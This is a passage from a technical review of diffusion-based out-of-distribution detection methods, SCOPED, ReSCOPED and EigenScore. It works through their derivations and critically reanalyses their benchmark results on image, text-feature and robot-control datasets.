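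Factory inspection largely avoids that problem, because a scratched bottle looks almost the same as an intact one and is about as hard to denoise. On MVTec-AD and VisA, two collections of product photographs, the method reached image-level AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best published figures among the ten methods in its comparison were 0.985 and 0.948, though the settings did not always match. In a more controlled comparison on MVTec-AD, reconstructing the image with the same kind of flow model gave 0.966.

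## The size of the score function against the curvature of the log-density

DiffPath has to take its steps in order because each starts where the last ended. SCOPED (Score-Curvature Out-of-distribution Proximity Evaluator for Diffusion), which Barkley and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, needs only one or two noise levels and can evaluate them in parallel. The curvature it measures is how sharply the log-density bends at a single point, whereas DiffPath's is how quickly a path's velocity changes.

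The norm of the score function is hard to interpret alone because its normal size depends on the data and the noise level. SCOPED divides the squared norm by the curvature at the same point:

$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{\kappa(x)}, \qquad \kappa(x) = -\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(x).$$

### Why the ratio should be near 1

The reason for dividing by the curvature is the Fisher-information identity. Differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

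$$\nabla^2\log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - (\nabla\log p)(\nabla\log p)^{\top}.$$

Now average both sides over samples from $p$. The first term on the right becomes the integral of $\nabla^2 p$, which is zero if the density and its slope vanish far from the data. Taking the trace of what remains gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p\,\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_p\,\kappa(x).$$

This identity holds only on average. It doesn't guarantee that $T(x)$ equals 1 for any particular input, or even that $T$ averages to 1, because the average of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the averages. For $T$ to be near 1 on almost every ID input, the squared norm and the curvature must nearly agree on each of those inputs. This is a further assumption about concentration in high dimensions, which Barkley and colleagues offer as a hypothesis motivated by typicality. The assumption holds for a Gaussian with equal variance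 in every direction, where $T$ is the squared length divided by its expected value. Their follow-up paper, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, notes that $T$ need not equal 1 at every typical point of non-Gaussian data.

A short calculation shows when the assumption is safe. SCOPED adds noise to an input before evaluating it, so the relevant density is $p_\sigma$. Differentiating Tweedie's formula relates its curvature to the posterior covariance $C$, the spread of clean inputs compatible with the noisy one (EigenScore uses the eigenvalues of this matrix):

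$$\sigma^2\kappa = d - \frac{\operatorname{tr}C}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{\|\hat\varepsilon\|^2}{d-\operatorname{tr}C/\sigma^2}.$$

The expected squared length of the added noise, given the noisy input, is $\|\hat\varepsilon\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}C/\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$T - 1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\varepsilon\|^2 \mid x_\sigma\big] - d}{\sigma^2\kappa}.$$

$T$ is the amount of noise the model predicts divided by $d$, the average amount added. It rises above 1 when the denoiser removes unfamiliar detail as noise. It can fall below 1 on an unusually smooth image, because a model trained on finely textured images leaves some of the added noise in its estimate of the image.

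For ID inputs, the numerator of $T-1$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 78 for a 32×32 colour image. If $\sigma^2\kappa$ is near 3000, $T$ typically stays within about 0.03 of 1. If $\sigma^2\kappa$ is only 100, the bound allows $T$ a standard deviation of nearly 0.8. The bound is therefore weakest at very low noise, where the noise is narrower than the data in most directions and $\sigma^2\kappa$ can be small.

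All of this applies to a model trained on the ID data. The image experiments use a model trained on CelebA, so when CIFAR-10 is the ID set there is no theoretical reason for its values to lie near 1.

### Estimating the curvature

The matrix of second derivatives has 3072 rows and columns for a 32×32 colour image. A Jacobian-vector product multiplies this matrix by a chosen vector without building the matrix, and takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass. Finding the exact trace this way would take 3072 products, one per coordinate.

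Hutchinson's estimator needs only one. Write $A = -\nabla^2\log p_\sigma$, draw a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute $v^\top A v$. On average, $v_iv_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v^\top A v\big] = \sum_i A_{ii} = \kappa.$$

The price is variance, which depends on how one draws $v$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v^\top A v) = 2\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}^2 \ \text{ for entries of } \pm1, \qquad 2\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2 \ \text{ for Gaussian entries.}$$

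Averaging $k$ probes divides the variance by $k$. If $A$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, a ±1 probe would be exact, while a Gaussian probe would have a relative error of $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 2.6%. That is as large as the natural spread of $T$ for Gaussian data, so one Gaussian probe would widen the spread by about 40%. Pixels in real images are correlated, so $A$ has off-diagonal entries and ±1 probes are noisy too.

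Barkley and colleagues argue that one probe is often enough. Probe noise shouldn't raise the false-alarm rate if the threshold comes from ID values computed the same way. But it makes the ID and OOD distributions overlap more, which matters most when the difference between them is small.

### The detector

In the image experiments, SCOPED works as follows:

1. Add noise to each ID reference image at timesteps $t=1$ and $t=300$.
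2. At each level, run one forward pass and one Jacobian-vector product, and compute $T_t$.
3. Fit a KDE $h_t$ to the ID values at each level.
4. Do the same computation for a test image, and take the larger anomaly score:

$$S(x) = \max_{t\in\{1,300\}}\big[-\log h_t\big(T_t(x)\big)\big].$$

With the KDE, the test is two-sided and ID values don't need to lie near 1. Taking the maximum flags an image that looks unusual at either level.

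Barkley and colleagues chose the timesteps without OOD data. They measured the fraction of an image's energy that is signal rather than noise, averaged over CIFAR-10. Timestep 1 preserves the finest detail. At timestep 300, about 95% of the energy is still signal, and this fraction starts to fall almost linearly. The corruption there is light, with root-mean-square noise about 23% as large as the image.

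When the anomaly scores are combined by taking their maximum, the level where the ID values of $T$ spread more widely can dominate, even if the other level separates the data better. A wider spread lowers the density, so spreading the values ten times more widely raises all the anomaly scores at that level by about 2.3. Something like this may have happened on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where timestep 1 alone scored 0.768, timestep 300 alone 0.460 and the two together 0.477. Converting each score to a percentile among ID scores before combining them would put the levels on the same scale.

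### The sign factor

Curvature is negative when $\operatorname{tr}C > d\sigma^2$, that is, when the clean images compatible with a noisy input are more spread out than the noise. This can happen between two distant clusters of data. $T$ is then negative, and it can jump from large positive to large negative values when the curvature is near zero. The KDE can handle this because such extreme values should be rare among ID inputs. Barkley and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but report that the curvature was always large in practice.

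They also multiply $T$ by a sign factor. They argue that $T$ has an ambiguous sign because squaring discards the score function's direction, while the trace keeps its sign. The factor is

$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \big[\nabla\log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big]_i\Big).$$

This factor is the sign of the score function's summed components, so it doesn't correct for negative curvature. By Tweedie's formula, the sum is positive when denoising makes the image brighter overall and negative when it makes the image darker. The factor therefore adds one bit about brightness to $T$. If the uncorrected values lie near 1, the corrected ones form clusters near 1 and −1, and the KDE reflects how often ID images fall into each. The Fisher-information identity doesn't justify including this bit.

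Barkley and colleagues call the factor necessary for stable performance on images, because it raised the average AUROC over 25 pairs of timesteps from 0.810 to 0.842. Grouping their results for timesteps 1 and 300 by ID set gives a different picture:

| ID set, averaged over three OOD sets | With sign factor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.741 | 0.871 |
| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| CelebA | 0.960 | 0.741 |
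| All nine pairs | 0.892 | 0.870 |

The factor helps only when the in-distribution set is CelebA, the model's own training data. On the other six pairs, it lowers the average AUROC from 0.934 to 0.858. The largest change is on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where it lowers the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.468.

The result of 0.863 would be remarkable for a model trained only on faces, but it falls to 0.408 when timestep 200 is used instead of 300. The theory does not predict such a large change between two similar noise levels, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have the same size and style. The result may depend on some detail of the implementation, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

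### Results on images

Barkley and colleagues used the same CelebA-trained model and resizing procedure as DiffPath. The table compares two-level SCOPED, SCOPED at timestep 300 alone, and an "oracle" that uses whichever single timestep gave the best result for each pair. The DiffPath figures are for the six-statistic version.

| ID against OOD | Two levels | One level | Oracle | DiffPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
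| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.964 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.940 | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.477 | 0.460 | 0.768 | 0.590 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.939 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.998 |
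| CelebA against SVHN | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.944 | 0.918 |

Two-level SCOPED beats DiffPath on four of the nine pairs, including all three with SVHN as the ID set. Its average is 0.026 lower, but it uses two forward passes and two Jacobian-vector products instead of DiffPath's ten forward passes. The second noise level adds little on average. It helps on all three CIFAR-10 pairs and slightly hurts on the other six.

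The published detector is of no use on the standard near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where its 0.477 is slightly below chance. The KDE cannot separate the two datasets because the OOD images' values fall where ID values are common, as they do for DiffPath-1D on CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

The curvature's contribution is also unclear. The ablations vary the timesteps and the sign factor but don't test the squared norm without the division. MSMA, which uses only norms, averages 0.928 on the same nine pairs, though with ten noise levels and models trained on the in-distribution data. Testing the squared norm alone at timesteps 1 and 300, with the same CelebA model and KDE, would show whether the Jacobian-vector products improve detection enough to justify the extra computation.

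Later comparisons have reused SCOPED's published figures without rerunning the method. Rouzoumka and colleagues copied its nine results into their table for GEPC. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.892 for SCOPED beside 0.931 for DiffPath, which overstates the gap because the 0.931 is an average over twelve pairs. DiffPath's average on SCOPED's nine pairs is 0.918.

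### What the oracle result shows about noise levels

The oracle uses one timestep per pair, so the fair comparison is with one-level SCOPED. The gap is 0.060, and about 95% of it comes from the three pairs with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The results at individual timesteps show why:

| Timestep | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.768 |
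| 100 | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.545 |
| 200 | 0.964 | 0.280 | 0.756 |
| 300 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.460 |
| 500 | 0.859 | 0.651 | 0.485 |

Timestep 200 is the best choice for detecting house numbers and the worst for detecting faces. A rule that uses only ID data cannot pick the best timestep for both, because it must pick the same one whichever OOD images appear later.

Barkley and colleagues' results also give an upper bound on what such a rule could achieve. A rule that always picked the timestep with the best average for each ID set would choose 1 for CIFAR-10, 200 for SVHN and 300 for CelebA, and would average 0.911 over all nine pairs. Among the timesteps tested, better selection from ID data could therefore recover at most 0.027 of the 0.060 gap. Recovering the remaining 0.033 would require knowing the OOD set. Even the 0.911 is optimistic, because finding those three timesteps required OOD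 results.

Across the 25 timestep combinations that Barkley and colleagues tested, the two-level version's average ranged from 0.776 to 0.897, although they describe it as robust to this choice. The average depended mostly on the later timestep. With a first timestep of 1, it was 0.778 for a second timestep of 100, 0.844 for 200, 0.892 for 300 and 0.874 for 400. The chosen pair is close to the best, but the signal-energy curve falls smoothly and gives no strong reason to prefer 300 to 200. One could instead keep the values of $T$ at several levels and fit one joint density, as MSMA does with norms. This would avoid choosing a single level but would require more evaluations.

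### The same ratio on encoder features

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, by the same group, moves the method from pixels to the features of a frozen encoder. The new version, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model of about 8 million parameters on the ID features, then fits a KDE to $T$ at a single noise level. Its formula has no sign factor.

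The noise level, $\sigma\approx0.1$, was chosen with a sweep on SVHN against CelebA, so this time the choice used an OOD set. The noise level matters less here than on pixels. Across 59 encoder-task combinations, covering images and text, performance was near its best over a broad range of noise levels.

Near-OOD detection improved greatly, but a much simpler method improved just as much. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with the covariance-scaled distance to the mean ID feature in the last column:

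| Frozen encoder | ReSCOPED | Covariance-scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, an image classifier | 0.759 | 0.869 |
| DINOv1, base size | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| DINOv2, base size | 0.894 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3, base size | 0.919 | 0.923 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.969 | 0.970 |

The rise from 0.477 to 0.969 therefore comes mainly from the features. On this pair, the ratio never performs better than a distance computed without a diffusion model.

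ReSCOPED scored higher than the distance in some other cases. With features from BERT, an older language model, it scored 0.815 and the distance 0.791 at detecting requests that a digital assistant was not built to handle. But with film-review sentences as the ID set, it scored 0.802 and the distance 0.965. With features from Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger model, the two methods' scores were within 0.003 of each other on both text tasks.

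### Control tasks

Barkley and colleagues also tested SCOPED on records of simulated robots. Each input is a transition, which consists of an observation, the robot's action, the next observation and the reward. They trained a separate diffusion model on each buffer (a stored set of transitions) and used only the noise level most likely to be sampled during training.

The first tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks. The researchers trained a control program, or policy, on each task and recorded its behaviour. With a humanoid robot, one policy learned to stand and another to walk. Values of $T$ for the task the diffusion model was trained on clustered tightly around 1, as the theory predicts, while values for the other task were higher and more spread out. The AUROC was 1.000 in all ten tests, which also covered easy and hard versions of two other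 tasks.

Four of the ten tests compared policies trained on the same task with different random seeds. A perfect score there shows that SCOPED can detect very small shifts, but this sensitivity could be a nuisance in practice, since the detector would flag a robot that does the same job slightly differently. The tests are also easier because the policies acted without randomness, so each buffer probably covers a narrow set of movements. Barkley and colleagues present these results as sanity checks and include no competing detector, so a simple distance measure might do equally well.

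D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot behaviour, gave more varied results. For each robot, Barkley and colleagues compared four buffers:

- Random: behaviour of an untrained policy.
- Medium: behaviour of a partly trained policy with about a third of expert performance.
- Expert: behaviour of a fully trained policy.
- Medium-replay: everything the medium policy did during its training.

Detection was nearly perfect for most pairs with the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker. It was harder with the four-legged ant, especially when the task was to separate medium behaviour from expert or medium-replay behaviour.

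Medium-replay is the most diverse buffer, but training on it did not give the best detector. Training on it was consistently worse than training on the other buffers for the hopper and walker, and helped only in some cases for the ant. Barkley and colleagues suggest that replay buffers mix noisy and inconsistent behaviour, while an expert covers a wide but coherent range of movements. They compare this with the image results, where the best source dataset was not simply the most varied one.

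The lower AUROC may simply reflect overlap between the buffers rather than a worse diffusion model. In these tests the training buffer is also the ID set, and a medium-replay buffer contains both early, nearly random behaviour and behaviour close to the medium policy's. Many transitions in the random and medium buffers should therefore resemble its contents, and a good detector should accept them. Training on one buffer and using another as the ID set, as in the image experiments, would separate the two explanations.

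## The eigenvalues of the denoiser's uncertainty

SCOPED's curvature contains the trace of the posterior covariance, which sums the uncertainty about the clean image over every direction in pixel space. EigenScore, which Shoushtari and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses only the few directions where that uncertainty is largest. Its premise is that a model trained on ID data has greater uncertainty when denoising an OOD input, which makes the leading eigenvalues of the posterior covariance larger. If so, OOD inputs always score high and a one-sided test is enough.

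These directions often correspond to visible features. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) computed them for heavily noised photographs of faces. Moving along one direction changed the colour of a moustache, while others changed the thickness of the lips or how far the mouth was open. The eigenvalue of a direction is the variance, along that direction, of the clean images compatible with the noisy one.

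### From the Jacobian to the covariance

The denoiser returns only the mean of the compatible clean images, but its derivative gives their spread. Write $y$ for the noisy input and $g$ for the density of the noise. Then

$$D(y) = \frac{\int x\,p(x)\,g(y-x)\,dx}{\int p(x)\,g(y-x)\,dx}.$$

Differentiating $g$ brings down the same factor $(x-y)/\sigma^2$ as in the proof of Tweedie's formula, so the quotient rule gives

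$$\nabla D(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[x(x-y)^\top \mid y\big] - \mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\,\mathbb{E}[x-y\mid y]^\top\Big).$$

The terms containing $y$ cancel. What remains in the brackets is the covariance of $x$ given $y$, so

$$C(y) = \sigma^2\,\nabla D(y).$$

The two-sheet example from the section on reconstruction gives a check, since the denoiser there is $m\tanh(my/\sigma^2)$. Its slope at the midpoint is $m^2/\sigma^2$. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives $m^2$, the variance of a coordinate that is equally likely to be $m$ or $-m$.

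The trace of $C$ is connected to the denoising error. If $x$ comes from the ID data,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-D(y)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\|^2 \,\big|\, y\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\operatorname{tr}C(y)\big].$$

The first step is to group the clean images by the noisy image they produced. Within each group, the mean squared distance from the mean is the trace of the group's covariance. This step requires $x$ to come from the distribution that defines $D$, so it fails for OOD data.

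### Computing the score

EigenScore needs only the largest eigenvalues of $C$. It finds them with subspace iteration, in a version that Manor and Michaeli adapted to denoisers so that it needs only forward passes. In the standard setting, with $K = 3$ eigenvalues and 20 noise draws per level, the method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the input $x$ at several levels, with independent draws at each.
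2. For each noised copy $y$, start from $K$ random directions.
3. Multiply each direction $v$ by the Jacobian, using two forward passes and a tiny constant $c$:

$$\nabla D(y)\,v \approx \frac{D(y+cv)-D(y-cv)}{2c}.$$

4. Make the resulting vectors perpendicular to one another and of unit length, then repeat step 3 until the directions settle.
5. Multiply the length of each final product by $\sigma^2$ to get the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$.
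6. Add the $K$ eigenvalues and combine the noise draws, for example by averaging, to get one number $\bar m_t(x)$ per noise level.
7. Standardise each number with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$ of the training images at that level, and add up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_t \frac{\bar m_t(x)-\mu_t}{s_t}.$$

Repeated multiplication works because it stretches the part of a vector along the leading eigenvector more than any other part. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the second, ten multiplications shrink the part along the second eigenvector by a factor of about 1,000 relative to the part along the first. Without step 4, all the vectors would converge on the leading direction. Step 7 standardises the eigenvalues because they grow with the noise, and DDPM-OOD standardises its distances for the same reason.

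The finite difference in step 3 is accurate enough for this purpose. Manor and Michaeli used a one-sided version with $c = 10^{-5}$ and, in most experiments, 50 iterations. On one image-restoration network, the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with those from automatic differentiation, and memory use fell from 12 to 2 gigabytes. They ran the networks in double precision because subtracting two nearly identical outputs in single precision loses most of the significant digits.

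They also checked whether the leading eigenvalue predicts the actual error along its eigenvector. The average ratio of actual to predicted error was 1.03 on 100 face images and 0.93 on 100 other photographs, where 1 would be perfect. These images resembled the networks' training data, so the check supports the method on ID inputs but doesn't show what the eigenvalues mean on OOD inputs.

### What heavy noise does to the spectrum

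Shoushtari and colleagues expect high noise levels to be less useful because differences between images disappear under uniform noise. The differences do disappear, but the lemma they use to support this has the wrong limit. In the lemma, every eigenvalue approaches $\sigma^2$ as the noise grows, so the spectrum flattens.

When noise swamps an image, the noisy version contains almost no information about the clean one. Every training image is then compatible with it, so $C$ approaches the covariance of the whole training set, and its eigenvalues stop growing once they reach the variances of the data. The proof bounds the second derivative of the log-density by a constant times $1/\sigma^2$, then wrongly treats $\sigma^2$ times that bound as vanishing. The product $\sigma^2\nabla^2\log p_\sigma$ is only bounded, and it approaches $-I$, which cancels the identity matrix in $C = \sigma^2(I+\sigma^2\nabla^2\log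 p_\sigma)$.

Gaussian data show both extremes. Along a direction where the data have variance $\lambda$, the posterior variance is $\lambda\sigma^2/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$:

| Data variance $\lambda$ | $\sigma = 0.01$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.010 |

The spectrum is flat at low noise, where every eigenvalue is close to $\sigma^2$. At high noise it is as uneven as the data's spectrum and becomes the same for every input.

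The measurements are consistent with both this corrected account and the original one. As the noise increased, the AUROC of the largest eigenvalue fell gradually, while those of the second and third fell more sharply.

The correction weakens the case for using only the leading eigenvalues. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the small ones contain mostly uniform noise, but under heavy noise they contain the low-variance directions of the training data. They also cite Ky Fan's theorem, which guarantees that the leading $K$ eigenvectors contain at least as much of the posterior variance as any other $K$ perpendicular directions, but the theorem doesn't imply that ID and OOD inputs differ most along those eigenvectors.

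### Does uncertainty have to rise on OOD inputs?

The central argument for EigenScore has two steps, neither of which holds in general: OOD inputs have a larger denoising error, and a larger error means a larger posterior covariance.

The first step relies on a proposition about the KL divergence between the ID distribution $p$ and the OOD distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int_0^\infty \Big(\mathbb{E}_p\|x-D_q\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x-D_p\|^2\Big)\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma^3}.$$

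This is the theorem behind DiffPath, rewritten with denoised images in place of noise predictions. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) had earlier derived a similar bound for trained denoisers. The proposition is correct, but both errors inside the integral are averages over the same data, so it shows that a denoiser built for other data does worse on $p$ than the denoiser built for $p$. With the two distributions swapped, it shows that the ID denoiser does worse on OOD data than an OOD denoiser would.

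A detector has no OOD denoiser. It applies $D_p$ to both datasets, so it needs $\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_p\|^2$ to exceed $\mathbb{E}_p\|x-D_p\|^2$. Shoushtari and colleagues write that their proposition guarantees this, but the proposition doesn't compare these two errors. In *DUO*'s terms for reconstruction error, it shows that the mismatch is never negative but leaves out the difference in difficulty between the datasets. That difference is why SVHN can have a lower pixel error than CIFAR-10 under a CIFAR-10 model.

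The paper's visual demonstration also compares two models on one dataset, whereas the relevant comparison would apply one model to two datasets. It denoises CelebA faces with a CelebA model and with a CIFAR-100 model, and the CIFAR-100 model gives blurrier faces and larger eigenvalues.

The second step fails because $\operatorname{tr}C$ equals the expected error only for ID data. A formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove in their appendix, covers the other cases. It holds for clean data from any distribution and for any smooth denoiser:

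$$\mathbb{E}\|x-D\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[2\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\nabla D + \|y-D\|^2 - \sigma^2 d\big].$$

Replacing $\sigma^2\nabla D_p$ by the ID model's posterior covariance $C$ splits the error on OOD data into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_p\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\operatorname{tr}C]}_{\text{predicted error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\|y-D_p\|^2+\operatorname{tr}C-\sigma^2 d\big]}_{\text{surprise}} .$$

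The surprise term is the amount of noise that the model infers minus the average amount added. It averages zero on ID data and can be positive or negative on OOD data. It equals $\sigma^2$ times the numerator of SCOPED's $T-1$, so SCOPED responds to this part of the error. EigenScore leaves it out and responds to the part that the model predicts.

An OOD input can thus have a large error without any rise in the posterior covariance. If the ID data are exactly Gaussian, the covariance is the same for every input, and EigenScore cannot detect any OOD inputs. The covariance can also fall. In the two-sheet example, a noisy point well outside both sheets almost certainly came from the nearer one, so its posterior variance is lower than that of ID points.

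Simple images may lower it too. Kadkhodaie and colleagues estimate the error of an idealised denoiser that works in a fixed set of patterns and weights each one as well as possible for the image. Up to a factor of about two, the error is

$$M\sigma^2 + \|x-x_M\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of patterns in the image that stand out above the noise and $x_M$ is the image rebuilt from those patterns alone. The trace of the posterior covariance plays the same role for a real denoiser. A house number needs few patterns, so its trace should be small even if the model never saw anything like it. This is only a guide, because a trained denoiser has to infer the weights from the noisy image.

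The leading eigenvalue could still plausibly rise on many OOD inputs, because they may fall between clusters of training images more often than ID inputs do. It becomes large when the noisy image is compatible with two quite different clean images, as with one of Manor and Michaeli's noisy digits, which could have been a 4 or a 9. Shoushtari and colleagues don't test this explanation. One could test it by examining the eigenvectors, which EigenScore discards, a limitation they acknowledge.

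The theory therefore doesn't determine whether OOD inputs have larger leading eigenvalues, how many eigenvalues to use or which noise levels to choose, so all three have to be found by experiment. Also, a trained network approximates $D_p$ well only near its training data, so its Jacobian on OOD inputs may not be close to any posterior covariance.

### Results on twelve pairs

Shoushtari and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with all images resized to 32×32. The table gives the results from the October 2025 version of their paper. The "fixed" column uses timesteps 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 for every pair. The "tuned" column uses different timesteps for each pair, listed in steps of 50 in the second column.

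| ID against OOD | Tuned timesteps | Tuned | Fixed | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 100–300 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 100–250 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 150–250 | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 100–200 | 0.884 | 0.869 | 0.618 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 150 | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.944 | 0.729 |
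| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 100 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.642 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 100–150 | 0.652 | 0.635 | 0.462 | 0.475 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 450–500 | 0.700 | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 150–200 | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.870 | 0.724 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 100–450 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.919 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 100–550 | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.941 |
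| SVHN against CelebA | 100–500 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.328 |
| Reported average | | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.817 | 0.784 |

(The tuned results, as printed, average 0.867.) DiffPath used a CelebA-trained model throughout. Its average here is far below the 0.931 reported in its original paper.

Tuned EigenScore beats DDPM-OOD on nine pairs and loses on the three with SVHN as the OOD set. These losses would make sense if plain images like SVHN's tend to have low posterior variance. DDPM-OOD avoids the problem by using a perceptual distance.

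EigenScore's most impressive result is 0.884 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Projection Regret reached 0.775 on that pair, and most other diffusion methods score below 0.65. When the two datasets are swapped, EigenScore drops to 0.652. A model trained on CIFAR-100's hundred varied classes may cover most of what CIFAR-10 contains, which would make CIFAR-10 images harder to detect as OOD.

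Comparing the two directions also shows that the eigenvalues contain information about what the model was trained on. If they depended only on the image, swapping the ID and OOD sets would turn an AUROC of 0.869 into 0.131, but with the same fixed settings the swapped result is 0.635. For all six pairs of datasets, the AUROCs for the two directions add up to more than 1.39, whereas they would add up to 1 for a score that ignores the training data.

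The eigenvalues don't always rise on OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, the fixed settings give 0.448, so faces tend to get slightly lower scores than the ID images, and a one-sided test would do worse than chance.

Shoushtari and colleagues also used TinyImageNet as a near-OOD set. EigenScore reached 0.973 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 0.888 with CIFAR-100. DiffPath reached 0.993 and 0.995 on the same tasks but was close to chance at separating the two CIFAR sets. As with MSMA, these results may reflect sharpness more than content.

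### The validation data behind 0.869

EigenScore's headline average depends on OOD examples, although the method is presented as unsupervised. For each pair of datasets, Shoushtari and colleagues used 500 ID and 500 OOD validation images to choose the timesteps and the way of combining noise draws. They tested the method on another 500 images from each of the same two datasets. No test image influenced the choices, but they were made using labelled examples of the kind of OOD input the method was supposed to detect.

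The best settings vary with the OOD set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the tuned detector uses three timesteps to detect CIFAR-100 images, timestep 150 alone for house numbers and timestep 100 alone for faces. An engineer who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect has to choose one setting for all of them.

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement from tuning comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the score rose from 0.448 to 0.700. Tuning on the validation images selected timesteps 450 and 500 for this pair. These are far from the usual range, and there would have been no reason to choose them without examples of faces.

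The fixed average of 0.834 is fairer, and it reduces EigenScore's lead over DDPM-OOD from 0.052 to 0.017. That lead comes entirely from the near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where EigenScore is ahead by 0.251. Over the other eleven pairs, DDPM-OOD averages 0.835 and fixed EigenScore 0.831. With 500 test images on each side, a single AUROC between 0.65 and 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so the near-OOD lead is far too large to come from sampling error, while the 0.004 difference on the other pairs is negligible.

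The abstract changed in a similar way. In the October 2025 version, and still on the project page, Shoushtari and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 5%" over the best baseline. In the ICLR 2026 proceedings, they report "up to 2%". The first figure matches the tuned lead and the second is close to the fixed one, so they may have dropped the tuning for each pair in the final version. They don't explain the revision in the abstract, and a change in the baselines could have had the same effect.

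### Which eigenvalues and noise levels help

The ablations by Shoushtari and colleagues vary the number of eigenvalues and timesteps. Grouping their results by the role of SVHN shows where the differences arise:

| Eigenvalues | Timesteps | SVHN as OOD | SVHN as ID | Other six pairs | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.820 | 0.977 | 0.782 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.797 | 0.983 | 0.785 | 0.838 |
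| 3 | 5 | 0.773 | 0.987 | 0.788 | 0.834 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.728 | 0.986 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.666 | 0.987 | 0.789 | 0.808 |

Average AUROC is highest with one eigenvalue and falls with more timesteps, although the paper's text describes "marginal improvements" from denser schedules. Nearly all of the drop occurs when SVHN is the OOD set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, going from five timesteps to ten lowers the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.627. Using more eigenvalues helps slightly when SVHN is the ID set and hurts when it is the OOD set, which again suggests that the sum partly measures how much detail an image contains.

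The number of noise draws hardly matters. Five draws per timestep average 0.832, and twenty average 0.834.

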